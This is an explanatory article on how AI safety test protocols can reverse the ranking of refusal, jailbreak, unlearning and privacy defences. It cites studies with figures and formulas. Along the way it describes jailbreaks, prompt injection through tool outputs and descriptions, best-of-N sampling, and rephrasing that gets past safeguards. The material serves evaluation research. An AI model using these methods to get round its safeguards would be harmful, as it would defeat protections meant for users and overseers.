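# When the best AI safety measure depends on how it is tested: rank reversals in refusal, jailbreak, unlearning and privacy research

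## What is a rank reversal, and what does a safety test consist of?

Developers add safety measures to AI models to reduce the harm the models can do. Researchers test these measures and rank them by score. A rank reversal occurs when one measure scores better than another under one set of test conditions but worse under a different set, although neither measure has changed.

A rank reversal appears in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), which compares five heuristic defences meant to stop an image classifier from revealing its training data. The test was membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Averaged over ordinary records, a defence called data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) looked the most private, with the attack picking out 1.3% of the training records while wrongly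 flagging at most 0.1% of the others. Against records built to resemble the most exposed ones, the same attack picked out 72.2%, the second-worst result of the five.

### The measures under test

A safety measure is anything that developers add to a model or system to reduce harm. Researchers also call it a defence when there is an attacker. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Input and output filters are separate classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, called the forget set. Researchers usually judge its success against a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Private training limits what a model can reveal about any one training record. Its best-known form, DP-SGD,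 clips each example's gradient (the change the example would make to the model) and adds random noise.

All of these can reduce utility, which is how well the model does its legitimate work. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a safety score means little without a utility score.

Two kinds of attack recur in this research. In a jailbreak, a user rewords or alters a harmful request until the model answers it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or the output of a software tool, that the model reads while working for someone else.

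### The parts of an evaluation protocol

An evaluation protocol is the full set of test conditions: the prompts, the attacker, the number of tries, the sampling settings, the judge, the metric and the averaging method. Papers often name only the prompts. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) points out that some well-known benchmarks, such as HarmBench and StrongReject, come with a scoring procedure, while others, such as AdvBench and XSTest, supply prompts and annotations without a fixed protocol. Two papers' results "on AdvBench" may therefore come from different tests.

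The prompts in a safety test are a sample of some larger population of harmful requests, and they may represent it poorly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected the prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, which were supposed to cover violations of AI providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A high jailbreak success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence of danger.

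Three things describe the attacker. Access is what the attacker can see or change, which may be only the model's text answers or its internal weights as well. Budget is how many tries or how much computing the attacker can use. Adaptation is whether the attacker takes the defence into account. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack targets that defence. For prompt injection, it also matters where the hostile text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, and changed nothing else.

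The judge is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. It can be as crude as a search for stock refusal phrases. The default judge is now another language model, which is flexible but expensive to use at scale.

The metric is calculated from the judge's verdicts. It is most often the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the rate usually counts requests rather than attempts, so a request on which one attempt in many succeeded scores the same as a request on which every attempt did. They examine a published comparison that reported success rates of 31% for an attack given one answer per request and 89% for an attack given the best of 392. They liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year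 survival under the new one.

The last step of a safety test is to average the results over requests, records, models or repeated runs. Both tests of DFKD used the same attack but averaged over different records, which accounts for the whole difference in its results.

### Sampling settings

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Suppose a model has just received a harmful request and only four openings are possible. The first column of figures shows the model's own probabilities, and the others show the chance of each opening under different decoding rules.

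| Next token | Model's probability (temperature 1) | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| "I" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "Step" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. At p = 0.8, the first token is not enough (0.60) but the first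 two are (0.85), so "Sure" is discarded.

A tester who uses greedy decoding will see this model open with "Sorry" every time, but a user who samples at temperature 1 will see "Sure" about once in ten answers, and at temperature 2 about once in six. The opening matters because later tokens depend on it. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from unlearning in which the model's confidence in the rest of a supposedly forgotten fact rises steeply once it has produced the first token.

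The last sampling setting is the budget k, the number of answers the tester draws for one request. The tester may average over all k answers to describe a typical one, or count only the worst to describe what a persistent user can obtain.

### Reversals, level shifts and collapses

Let R(A, e) be the risk score of measure A under protocol e, with lower scores better. Measures A and B reverse between protocols e and f when

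sign[R(A, e) − R(B, e)] ≠ sign[R(A, f) − R(B, f)].

Sakib and colleagues use this formula for pairs of models. Read literally, it also counts a pair that ties under one protocol and differs under the other. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, classify such ties separately and reserve "strict reversal" for pairs in which each member wins under one protocol. The strict sense is the useful one for choosing between measures, because a tie under one protocol gives no reason to change a choice based on the other.

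Most changes of protocol change the scores, but many leave the ranking the same, which is called a level shift. The scores need not change by equal amounts. If A goes from 5% to 40% and B from 10% to 90%, A is still ahead. Reisizadeh and colleagues report something close to a pure level shift for unlearning, where leakage rose sharply with k but the ranking of methods stayed the same on almost all their benchmarks. *Safety Instincts* (2025) gives another example from jailbreak defence, where three judges produced different absolute scores but all ranked the same defence first. A level shift can still be alarming, since it may show that even the best available measure is far too weak.

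In a collapse, the order of the measures disappears rather than reverses. This can happen when a test is so severe that every measure fails on nearly every request and the scores bunch at the ceiling. Large sampling budgets easily cause this. For example, a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each draw yields at least one harmful answer in 392 draws about 98% of the time. If two measures score 99% and 100%, a change in their order should not guide a choice between them. An easy test can cause the same problem at the floor, where every measure scores near zero.

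Sometimes a safety measure does better than no defence in one test and worse in another. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's instruction to the model. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with the defence and 51.1% without it. This is a rank reversal in which B is the undefended model. It is worse news for a developer than most reversals, because the better choice under the second test is to add nothing. However, the second gap is only 3.5 points, measured on three models and one set of banking tasks, and could be due to chance.

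The opposite of a reversal is dominance, where measure A is at least as good as measure B under every protocol considered and better under at least one. In the same experiment, a filter that withholds tools from the model brought attack success to 0% by both routes and so dominated the repeated instruction. But the filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed from 64.6% to 27.1%, while the share with the repeated instruction was 72.9%, so the filter no longer dominates if utility is included as a test.

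### Counting reversals

To compare more than two measures, researchers use the pairwise inversion rate, which is the share of all pairs that change order between two protocols. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, gives attack success rates for several defences on the model Vicuna-7b. Four of these defences serve as an example: a filter that rejects improbable-looking text (PPL), a classifier for suspicious prompts (Prompt Guard), a check that repeats the request with random parts removed (RA-LLM), and extra safety training (Safety-Tuned).

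| Defence | Success of the attack Morpheus | Rank | Success of the attack Random Search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 5% | 1 | 22% | 1 |
| Safety-Tuned | 43% | 2 | 36% | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | 50% | 3 | 58% | 4 |
| PPL | 55% | 4 | 25% | 2 |

Four defences make six pairs. PPL ranks below Safety-Tuned and Prompt Guard under the first attack and above both under the second. The other four pairs keep their order, so the inversion rate is 2/6, or 33%.

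Kendall's tau expresses the same count on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the inversion rate. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For unrelated rankings it is 0 on average, because half of the pairs disagree by chance.

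Sakib and colleagues found that 35 of 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order between their two points of entry. That corresponds to a tau of about 0.10, so the ranking at one point of entry is almost no help in predicting the ranking at the other. Rankings were much more stable in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), which ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and found a mean tau of 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so on average less than one pair changed order between two wordings.

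Neither number shows where in the ranking the swaps occur. In the small example, RA-LLM stays first, so a developer who wants only the best defence can ignore both reversals. A count also treats a swap across 30 points the same as a swap across one point, and *False Floors* (2026) shows that sampling noise alone can produce many inversions.

For more than two protocols, Li and colleagues use a flip rate, which is the share of protocols under which a pair's order goes against the majority. It is 0 when no strict reversal occurs, and it cannot exceed 50%.

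### Defences, models and attacks

Studies in this field rank three kinds of thing, but only rankings of defences directly compare safety measures. Rankings of models are the most common. Li and colleagues could produce all six possible orders of three models on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, by varying the prompt template, the decoding, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. Those models differ in their training data, size and design as well as in their safety training, so the result shows that a protocol can change the ranking of models, but not that it would change the ranking of two safety measures on the same model.

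Rankings of attacks are less directly related to rank reversals among defences. *INSEP* (2026), a study of defences against attacks that remove a model's refusals, found that no single attack was strongest against every defence and every base model. It concludes that a test with only one attack would rank defences according to the attack the tester chose. That is a real danger, but the order of attacks can change without changing the order of defences. Suppose one attack succeeds 30% of the time against defence A and 60% against B, and another succeeds 40% of the time against A and 50% against B. The second attack is stronger against A and the first is stronger against B, but A is the better defence against both.

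## Why can the order change at all?

Two safety measures with the same average failure rate can fail in different ways. One may fail every time on a few requests, while the other fails occasionally on all of them. Changing the test protocol can give one kind of failure more weight than the other. Sampling noise can also reverse the order of two measures with close scores, but the mechanisms below would change the order even without it.

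### Repeated tries

Suppose a model answers a particular request harmfully with probability p on each try. The chance that k answers are all safe is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose measure A always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while measure B has a 1% chance of failing each time any request is sent. The table shows the share of requests on which each measure fails at least once.

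| Answers per request (k) | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63.4% |

With one answer per request, B looks ten times safer. B's failure rate first exceeds A's at k = 11, and at k = 100 B fails on about 63% of requests. A stays at 10% because its result on any given request is always the same.

Both patterns are extreme, but real designs lean towards one or the other. A separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will keep blocking a request it has blocked once. A model that assesses the request while writing its answer makes a new decision on every try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a self-check defence of this second type, on four models. Turning off random sampling cut failures by a larger percentage with SAGE than in the undefended models, and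 the gap was 29 to 82 percentage points. For a defence that took its verdict from a separate, fixed model, the gap ranged from −5 to 25 points.

The formula assumes independent tries and a fixed p. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that it may not describe an attacker who adapts between tries. It also fails if the tries only repeat each other. Zhang and colleagues found that their target model had been running at temperature 0, so 100 answers to the same prompt amounted to one answer repeated. They reran the main experiment at temperature 1.

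Small values of p occur in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for one answer to each of 50 harmful requests, their judge model classified none of the answers as harmful. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and temperature, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

For most measures, p varies between requests, and the score at k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all requests. A request with p well above 1/k will almost certainly fail within k tries, and one with p well below 1/k probably will not. A test with k = 100 therefore roughly counts the requests with p above 1%, whereas a test with k = 1 averages p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that requests with very small p determine the curve at large k. The chance that a single request survives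 k tries falls exponentially with k, but if enough requests have p close to zero, the share of all requests that survive falls only as a power of k.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the belief that rankings stay the same regardless of the number of tries "fragile". In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another with a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for the other. These tests compared two attacks on one model, but the same arithmetic applies to two defences under one attack.

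For unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the curve by the leakage L₁ from a single answer and a growth rate γ. Leakage after k answers is about 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ). A method with L₁ = 2% and γ = 0.2 leaks far less at first than one with L₁ = 20% and γ = 0.1, but leaks more from the eighth answer on. The stable rankings in their own tests suggest that few methods combined much lower initial leakage with much faster growth.

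### When no crossing is possible

We can sort the requests by failure probability, from highest to lowest, separately for measures A and B. If A's probability is never higher than B's at the same position, A is at least as good as B for every k. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p, each of A's terms is no larger than B's, so A's average is no larger either. A may still do worse than B on particular requests, as long as B has failure probabilities at least as high on others.

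Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Let F_A(u) be the share of requests whose failure probability under A is at most u. The condition is that F_A(u) ≥ F_B(u) for every u. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, and Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, both use a formula that shows why it works. They apply it to success at solving problems, but it holds equally for failures of a safety measure:

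R_B(k) − R_A(k) = k ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(k−1) [F_A(u) − F_B(u)] du,

where R(k) is the share of requests with at least one failure in k answers. The factors outside the square brackets are never negative. If the bracket is never negative either, B cannot have the lower failure rate at any k. Raising k only moves the weight towards small values of u.

Both papers also prove that the two curves can cross no more often than F_A and F_B do. In the worked example, F_A is higher for u below 1% and F_B is higher from there up to 100%, so the curves can cross at most once. More complicated distributions allow more crossings, and Liu constructed cases with up to six. Tests at k = 1 and k = 100 can therefore agree on the order while a test at k = 20 gives the opposite order.

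Dominance guarantees a stable order but isn't necessary for one. If A always failed on 0.5% of requests instead of 10%, it would beat B at every k, even though F_A and F_B would still cross. To check for dominance, a tester needs a failure rate for each request, not just a single attack success rate.

### Measures that fail to different causes

Repeated tries are one case of a more general condition. Suppose that every score were the sum of an effect of the measure and an effect of the protocol:

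R(A, e) = m(A) + t(e).

The difference between A and B would then be m(A) − m(B) under every protocol. A harsher protocol would raise both scores by the same amount, so the order could not change. A reversal therefore requires an interaction, meaning that changing the protocol affects one measure more than the other.

The table illustrates this with two defences from the TeleAI-Safety example, PPL (a text filter) and Safety-Tuned (extra training). The last two columns give the scores the additive model would predict from the row and column averages.

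| Defence | Morpheus, measured | Random Search, measured | Morpheus, additive | Random Search, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 55% | 25% | 49.25% | 30.75% |
| Safety-Tuned | 43% | 36% | 48.75% | 30.25% |

The defences average 40% and 39.5% over the two attacks, so the additive model puts PPL half a point behind under each. PPL was actually 12 points behind under Morpheus and 11 points ahead under Random Search, so nearly all of the difference between the defences comes from the interaction.

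An interaction this large suggests that the defences have different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues separated two such weaknesses in an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B by independently varying whether the attacker re-expressed the request in another form and whether the attacker changed the request's surface between tries. Re-expressing the request raised SAGE's failures from 7 to 67 out of 100 requests. Changing the surface raised a request-screening classifier's failures from 13 to 57. Neither defence was clearly sensitive to the other change. A tester who used only one of these changes would make one defence look fragile and miss the other's weakness.

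The additive argument does not depend on measuring in percentage points. If A goes from 2% to 20% and B from 4% to 40%, the gap grows from 2 points to 20, which looks like an interaction. But B fails twice as often as A both times, so the effects add on a logarithmic scale. Psychologists call such interactions removable, and Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, warn against drawing conclusions from them about underlying processes. A reversal is not removable because, as *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, a transformation that preserves the order of the values cannot undo an interaction in which the lines cross. Medical statisticians call this case a qualitative interaction, which *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* defines as one where one treatment is better for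 some patients and the alternative is better for the rest.

A protocol choice can therefore change scores greatly and still have little effect on the ranking. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changing only the wording of the judge's instructions moved harmful-response rates by up to 24.2 points, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates two sources of variance in ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Only the disagreements about particular answers can reorder safety measures, and only if the disputed answers come more from one measure than from another.

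### Average against worst case

In an average, good results on most requests can offset bad results on a few. A worst-case score prevents this, but "worst case" can mean the worst answer or the worst request, and the two can rank measures in opposite orders. In the worked example, A is better if the tester scores each request by the worst of 100 answers. B is better if the tester looks only at the request with the highest failure rate, because A always fails on that request and B fails 1% of the time.

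Zhang and colleagues' results show the effect of judging a defence by its worst answer to each request. On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries on each of 100 requests, SAGE had failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The percentages imply that SAGE let through about 20 harmful answers across its 12 requests, while the classifier let through about 440 across its 10. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to count as a reversal, but SAGE's roughly twentyfold lead on single tries had disappeared.

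DFKD, the privacy defence that looked best only on average, shows how the order can change when defences are judged by their worst-protected record. The version of measure A that always fails on 0.5% of requests has the same weakness. Its average is better than B's at every k, but a person whose data fell in that 0.5% would have no protection.

### Moving a threshold

Many filters give each request a risk score and block those above a threshold. A lower threshold lets through fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Every threshold therefore produces a pair of error rates, and all the pairs together form a curve. The curves of two filters can cross, as in this invented example:

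| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed by filter A | Harmful requests missed by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 12% |

B is the better filter for a developer who can tolerate blocking only 1% of harmless requests, and A is better for one who can tolerate 10%. Researchers often summarise the whole curve with the area under it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that two classifiers can have the same area even when one performs better at the threshold that matters.

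Tests that use a threshold to detect failures have the same problem. The test of DFKD measured the attack at one point on its error curve, a 0.1% limit on wrongly flagged records, and a looser limit could change the order of the defences. Some judges also use a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. One judge used by Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as harmful when its risk score exceeded 0.5.

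### Tuning to the test

Developers can create an interaction by tuning a measure on one test protocol. Suppose measure B leads measure A by 10 points on each of two tests. A's developers then tune it on the first test, and its score rises by 15 points there but only 5 on the second. A now leads by 5 points on the first test and still trails by 5 on the second. A improved on both tests, and they now rank the measures differently only because its gains were unequal.

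Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method, RULE, is tuned in this way to repeated sampling. During training, it repeatedly samples answers from the current model, finds those that leak most, and adds them to the forget set. On the benchmark TOFU, RULE leaked almost nothing even in 128 answers. On a second benchmark, MUSE-News, it beat earlier methods at most sampling budgets. Tuning against repeated sampling is sensible because the threat is realistic, but RULE's lead under that protocol is weaker evidence about tests that probe the model in other ways.

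The best-measured case of tuning that helps when a model gets few tries at a problem but hurts when it gets many comes from mathematics. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when a program confirms that its answer is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that models trained this way solved more problems than their base models with few tries, but fewer with tens or hundreds.

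Yang confirmed such a crossing for two small models and found none for two larger ones. One of the small models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, led its base model by 7.6 points with one try and trailed it by 2 points with 128. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. In a controlled experiment, four versions of one base model trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base at around 200 tries. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 4,096, so further training does not always cause this loss.

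Liu proves when this kind of loss is unavoidable in a simplified model where training shifts probability between problem-solving strategies. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any update that raises the single-try success rate must make the model worse at some problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can shift probability towards it without making the model worse at any problem.

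## Does the best unlearning method change when answers are sampled?

Most pairs of unlearning methods keep the same order when more answers are sampled. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured leakage at eight sampling budgets on two benchmarks, and their tables allow 31 comparisons between methods. The order changes in only two of these when the number of answers per question rises from one to 128. The ranking depends far more on the goal of unlearning. On one of the benchmarks, the best method becomes the worst if the goal is to make the model behave like one that never saw the data, instead of making it leak as little as possible.

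### Measuring the worst of k answers

The TOFU benchmark contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The model must forget 20 of these authors, which gives 400 test questions. MUSE-News has 100 test questions about BBC news articles. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology.

For each question, the researchers sampled 200 answers from the unlearned model and scored each one for leakage. On TOFU, an answer scores 1 if a separate language model finds that it implies the true answer, and 0 otherwise. On MUSE-News, where the true answers are a few keywords, the score is the share of those keywords that the answer contains in the right order.

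Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent answers to the same question. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw k answers and take the highest score. That is correct on average but noisy, and it wastes the rest of the 200 answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead average the highest score over every possible set of k answers from the n they have drawn. If c of the n answers leak and the score is 0 or 1, this average is

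1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 200 answers to a question leak. The estimate is 1% for k = 1, 54% for k = 64 and 87% for k = 128. For graded scores, the researchers sort the answers from the lowest score s₍₁₎ to the highest s₍ₙ₎, set s₍₀₎ = 0, and compute

Σⱼ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎) [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)].

Leakage depended more on top-p than on temperature. On TOFU, it barely rose with k at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but rose clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. At top-p 0.2, the model always picks the most probable token when that token's probability is above 20%, so it mostly behaves as it would under greedy decoding. Drawing 128 answers at that setting is therefore little harder a test than drawing one. On MUSE-News, both settings mattered, though top-p again had the larger effect.

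### The two crossings

Reisizadeh and colleagues claim that rankings are mostly stable across changes in temperature, top-p and k, including under greedy decoding. Their TOFU results at temperature 1 and top-p 1 mostly support this.

The methods differ in how they train the model to unlearn the forget set. GradDiff lowers the probability of the forget answers while training normally on a retain set, the data the model should still know. NPO (negative preference optimisation) penalises the model for giving the forget answers more probability than the original model did. BLUR-NPO uses the same penalty but sets priorities between forgetting and retaining. LoUK trains only a small number of weights. PMC repeatedly trains the model on whichever of its own answers a preference model favours.

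| Method | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
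| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Lower leakage and higher scores on retained questions are better. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO when one answer is sampled and slightly less with 64, but more with 128. This is probably because LoUK leaves more questions with a small chance of leaking, which shows up only when many answers are sampled. No other pair of methods changes order.

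Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise each method with a fitted curve, but the curves do not show this crossing. At k = 128 they predict leakage of 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO, which would still put LoUK ahead, and they do not cross until k is in the tens of thousands. LoUK's measured leakage rises faster at large k than its curve predicts. A tester who compares methods by their fitted growth rates could therefore miss the reversal.

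The second crossing involves RULE, the researchers' own method, which trains a model against its own leaking answers. RULE starts from a model that has already had ordinary unlearning and runs three rounds, with 20 answers per forget question on TOFU and 50 on MUSE-News. It also adds good answers to the retain set. On MUSE-News the researchers started from the BLUR-NPO model, so comparing RULE-NPO with BLUR-NPO there shows what the extra training did to a single model.

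| MUSE-News | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE-NPO | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

BLUR-NPO leaks less than RULE-NPO when one answer is sampled, but more when two or more are. These are the two best methods on the benchmark, so the reversal changes which one a developer would choose. BLUR-NPO's published scores of 0.12 for leak@1 and 0.28 for leak@2 cannot both be right. The higher of two scores is never more than their sum, so leak@2 is at most twice leak@1, which is 0.24, or 0.25 allowing for rounding.

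Other rows of the MUSE-News table have a similar problem. Each additional answer should add less leakage than the one before it, yet NPO's leakage rises 5 points with the two answers added between k = 2 and k = 4, and 17 points with the next four. This could happen if the researchers drew a separate batch of answers for each k, which would also make the figures noisier. RULE-NPO's lead at large k is wide enough that the noise probably does not matter. But the reversal also depends on BLUR-NPO's lead at k = 1, which is much less secure, at three points on 100 questions.

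### How much is noise?

Neither table gives intervals, but Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one TOFU evaluation with 25 random seeds. The standard deviation rose from 0.1 points at k = 1 to 0.7 points at k = 128. They label the model RULE-GradDiff, but its averages match those of GradDiff. If LoUK and BLUR-NPO vary by similar amounts, random variation in sampling does not explain the 5-point gap between them at k = 128.

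But the seeds changed only the sampled answers, not the questions or the training run. If we treat the 400 questions as a sample of possible questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent leakage rates of this size is up to about 3.5 points. Using the same questions for both methods may reduce that error, but a 5-point gap is still weak evidence about other questions.

Results also vary between training runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found, with image classifiers, that unlearning results can be unrepresentative if the original model was trained only once. Repeating only the unlearning step did not solve the problem.

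The same group's later experiments suggest that language models have this problem too. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same methods on the same benchmarks and base models. At k = 64 on MUSE-News, GradDiff leaked 82% and NPO 90% in the 2025 results, while GradDiff leaked 93.2% and NPO 90.9% in the 2026 results. The order of the two methods reversed although the sampling budget, temperature and top-p were the same. The cause could be a change in training settings or chance. GradDiff's leakage rose by 11 points, twice the gap between LoUK and BLUR-NPO.

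The 2026 paper also reports more reversals between an ordinary leakage score and leak@64. Its new method, PARS, trains the model to make information about the forget set harder to recover from its internal layers. RMU, an older method, scrambles some of the model's internal representations.

| TOFU, 2026 results | Ordinary score | Rank | leak@64 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARS | 13.0% | 1 | 73.7% | 1 |
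| SimNPO | 15.6% | 2 | 76.4% | 3 |
| RMU | 17.4% | 3 | 96.7% | 5 |
| NPO | 18.6% | 4 | 75.9% | 2 |
| GradDiff | 22.4% | 5 | 80.5% | 4 |

Three of the ten pairs change order. The swap between NPO and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, depends on half a point at k = 64 and could easily be noise. RMU falls much further, leaking on almost every question within 64 answers, more than the original model, which leaks on 84.3%. On MUSE-News, three of 15 pairs change order, and so does the top method. SURE, a variant of NPO, beats PARS on the ordinary score (38.7% against 40.1%, where lower is better) but does worse at k = 64 (88.7% against 80.6%). These tables give no intervals either, but they weaken the claim that rankings are almost always stable.

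WMDP adds little evidence about rankings, because the 2025 experiments used it to compare only RMU and NPO. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% at every k, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But NPO had damaged the model, which produced gibberish when it had to answer freely. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

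RMU leaked more as k grew. This increase is hard to interpret on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of choosing the right option at least once in 16 tries. Leakage also rose on free-form answers judged by another model, which is better evidence that knowledge remained.

### Zero leakage or the retrained reference?

The comparisons so far treat the method that leaks least as the best. But on TOFU, the retrained model used as a reference scores 0.169 with one answer and 0.622 with 128. It never saw the forget set, so it must be guessing. On MUSE-News, one question asks which number replaced bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. At least one of the retrained model's 64 answers gave the correct number, 669.

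If the goal is to match the retrained reference model, a method can leak too little as well as too much. The table shows each method's leakage on TOFU minus the reference model's, in percentage points.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | +3.7 | +9.6 | +12.7 | +12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | −6.0 | −7.3 | −6.9 | −7.0 |
| LoUK | −12.0 | −17.6 | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| PMC | −15.9 | −33.3 | −44.2 | −47.3 |
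| RULE-GradDiff | −16.8 | −37.4 | −53.6 | −58.1 |

NPO is closest to the reference at k = 1 and k = 2, BLUR-NPO from k = 4 to k = 64, and LoUK at k = 128. At every budget, RULE-GradDiff leaks least and is furthest from the reference.

Even switching from greedy decoding to a single sampled answer changes which method is closest to the retrained model. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model leaks on 8.3% of questions, BLUR-NPO on 9.5% and NPO on 19.0%, so BLUR-NPO is much closer. With sampling, the average rates are 16.8% for the retrained model, 11.1% for BLUR-NPO and 20.5% for NPO, so NPO is closer. However, if the six methods in this comparison are ranked by how little they leak, their order stays the same.

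LoUK's close match to the reference at k = 128 is weak evidence in its favor, because its leakage is rising faster than the reference's and may exceed it at larger k. BLUR-NPO stays 6 to 8 points below the reference at all eight budgets and is the closest to it on average.

For privacy, the retrained reference is usually the better standard. A person who asks a company to erase their data wants that data to stop influencing the model, and retraining without it would achieve this. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) calls the retrained model a common gold standard for privacy-oriented unlearning. A model that leaks far less than the reference may reveal something about the erased data. If it almost never gives a correct answer that a model retrained without the data would often give by chance, an observer could infer that the question concerned someone in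 the forget set.

Matching average leakage is only a minimum requirement, because two models can have the same average and leak on different questions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should also resemble the retrained one internally. For a phone number or a password, the two goals are nearly the same, since a model that never saw it would almost never produce it.

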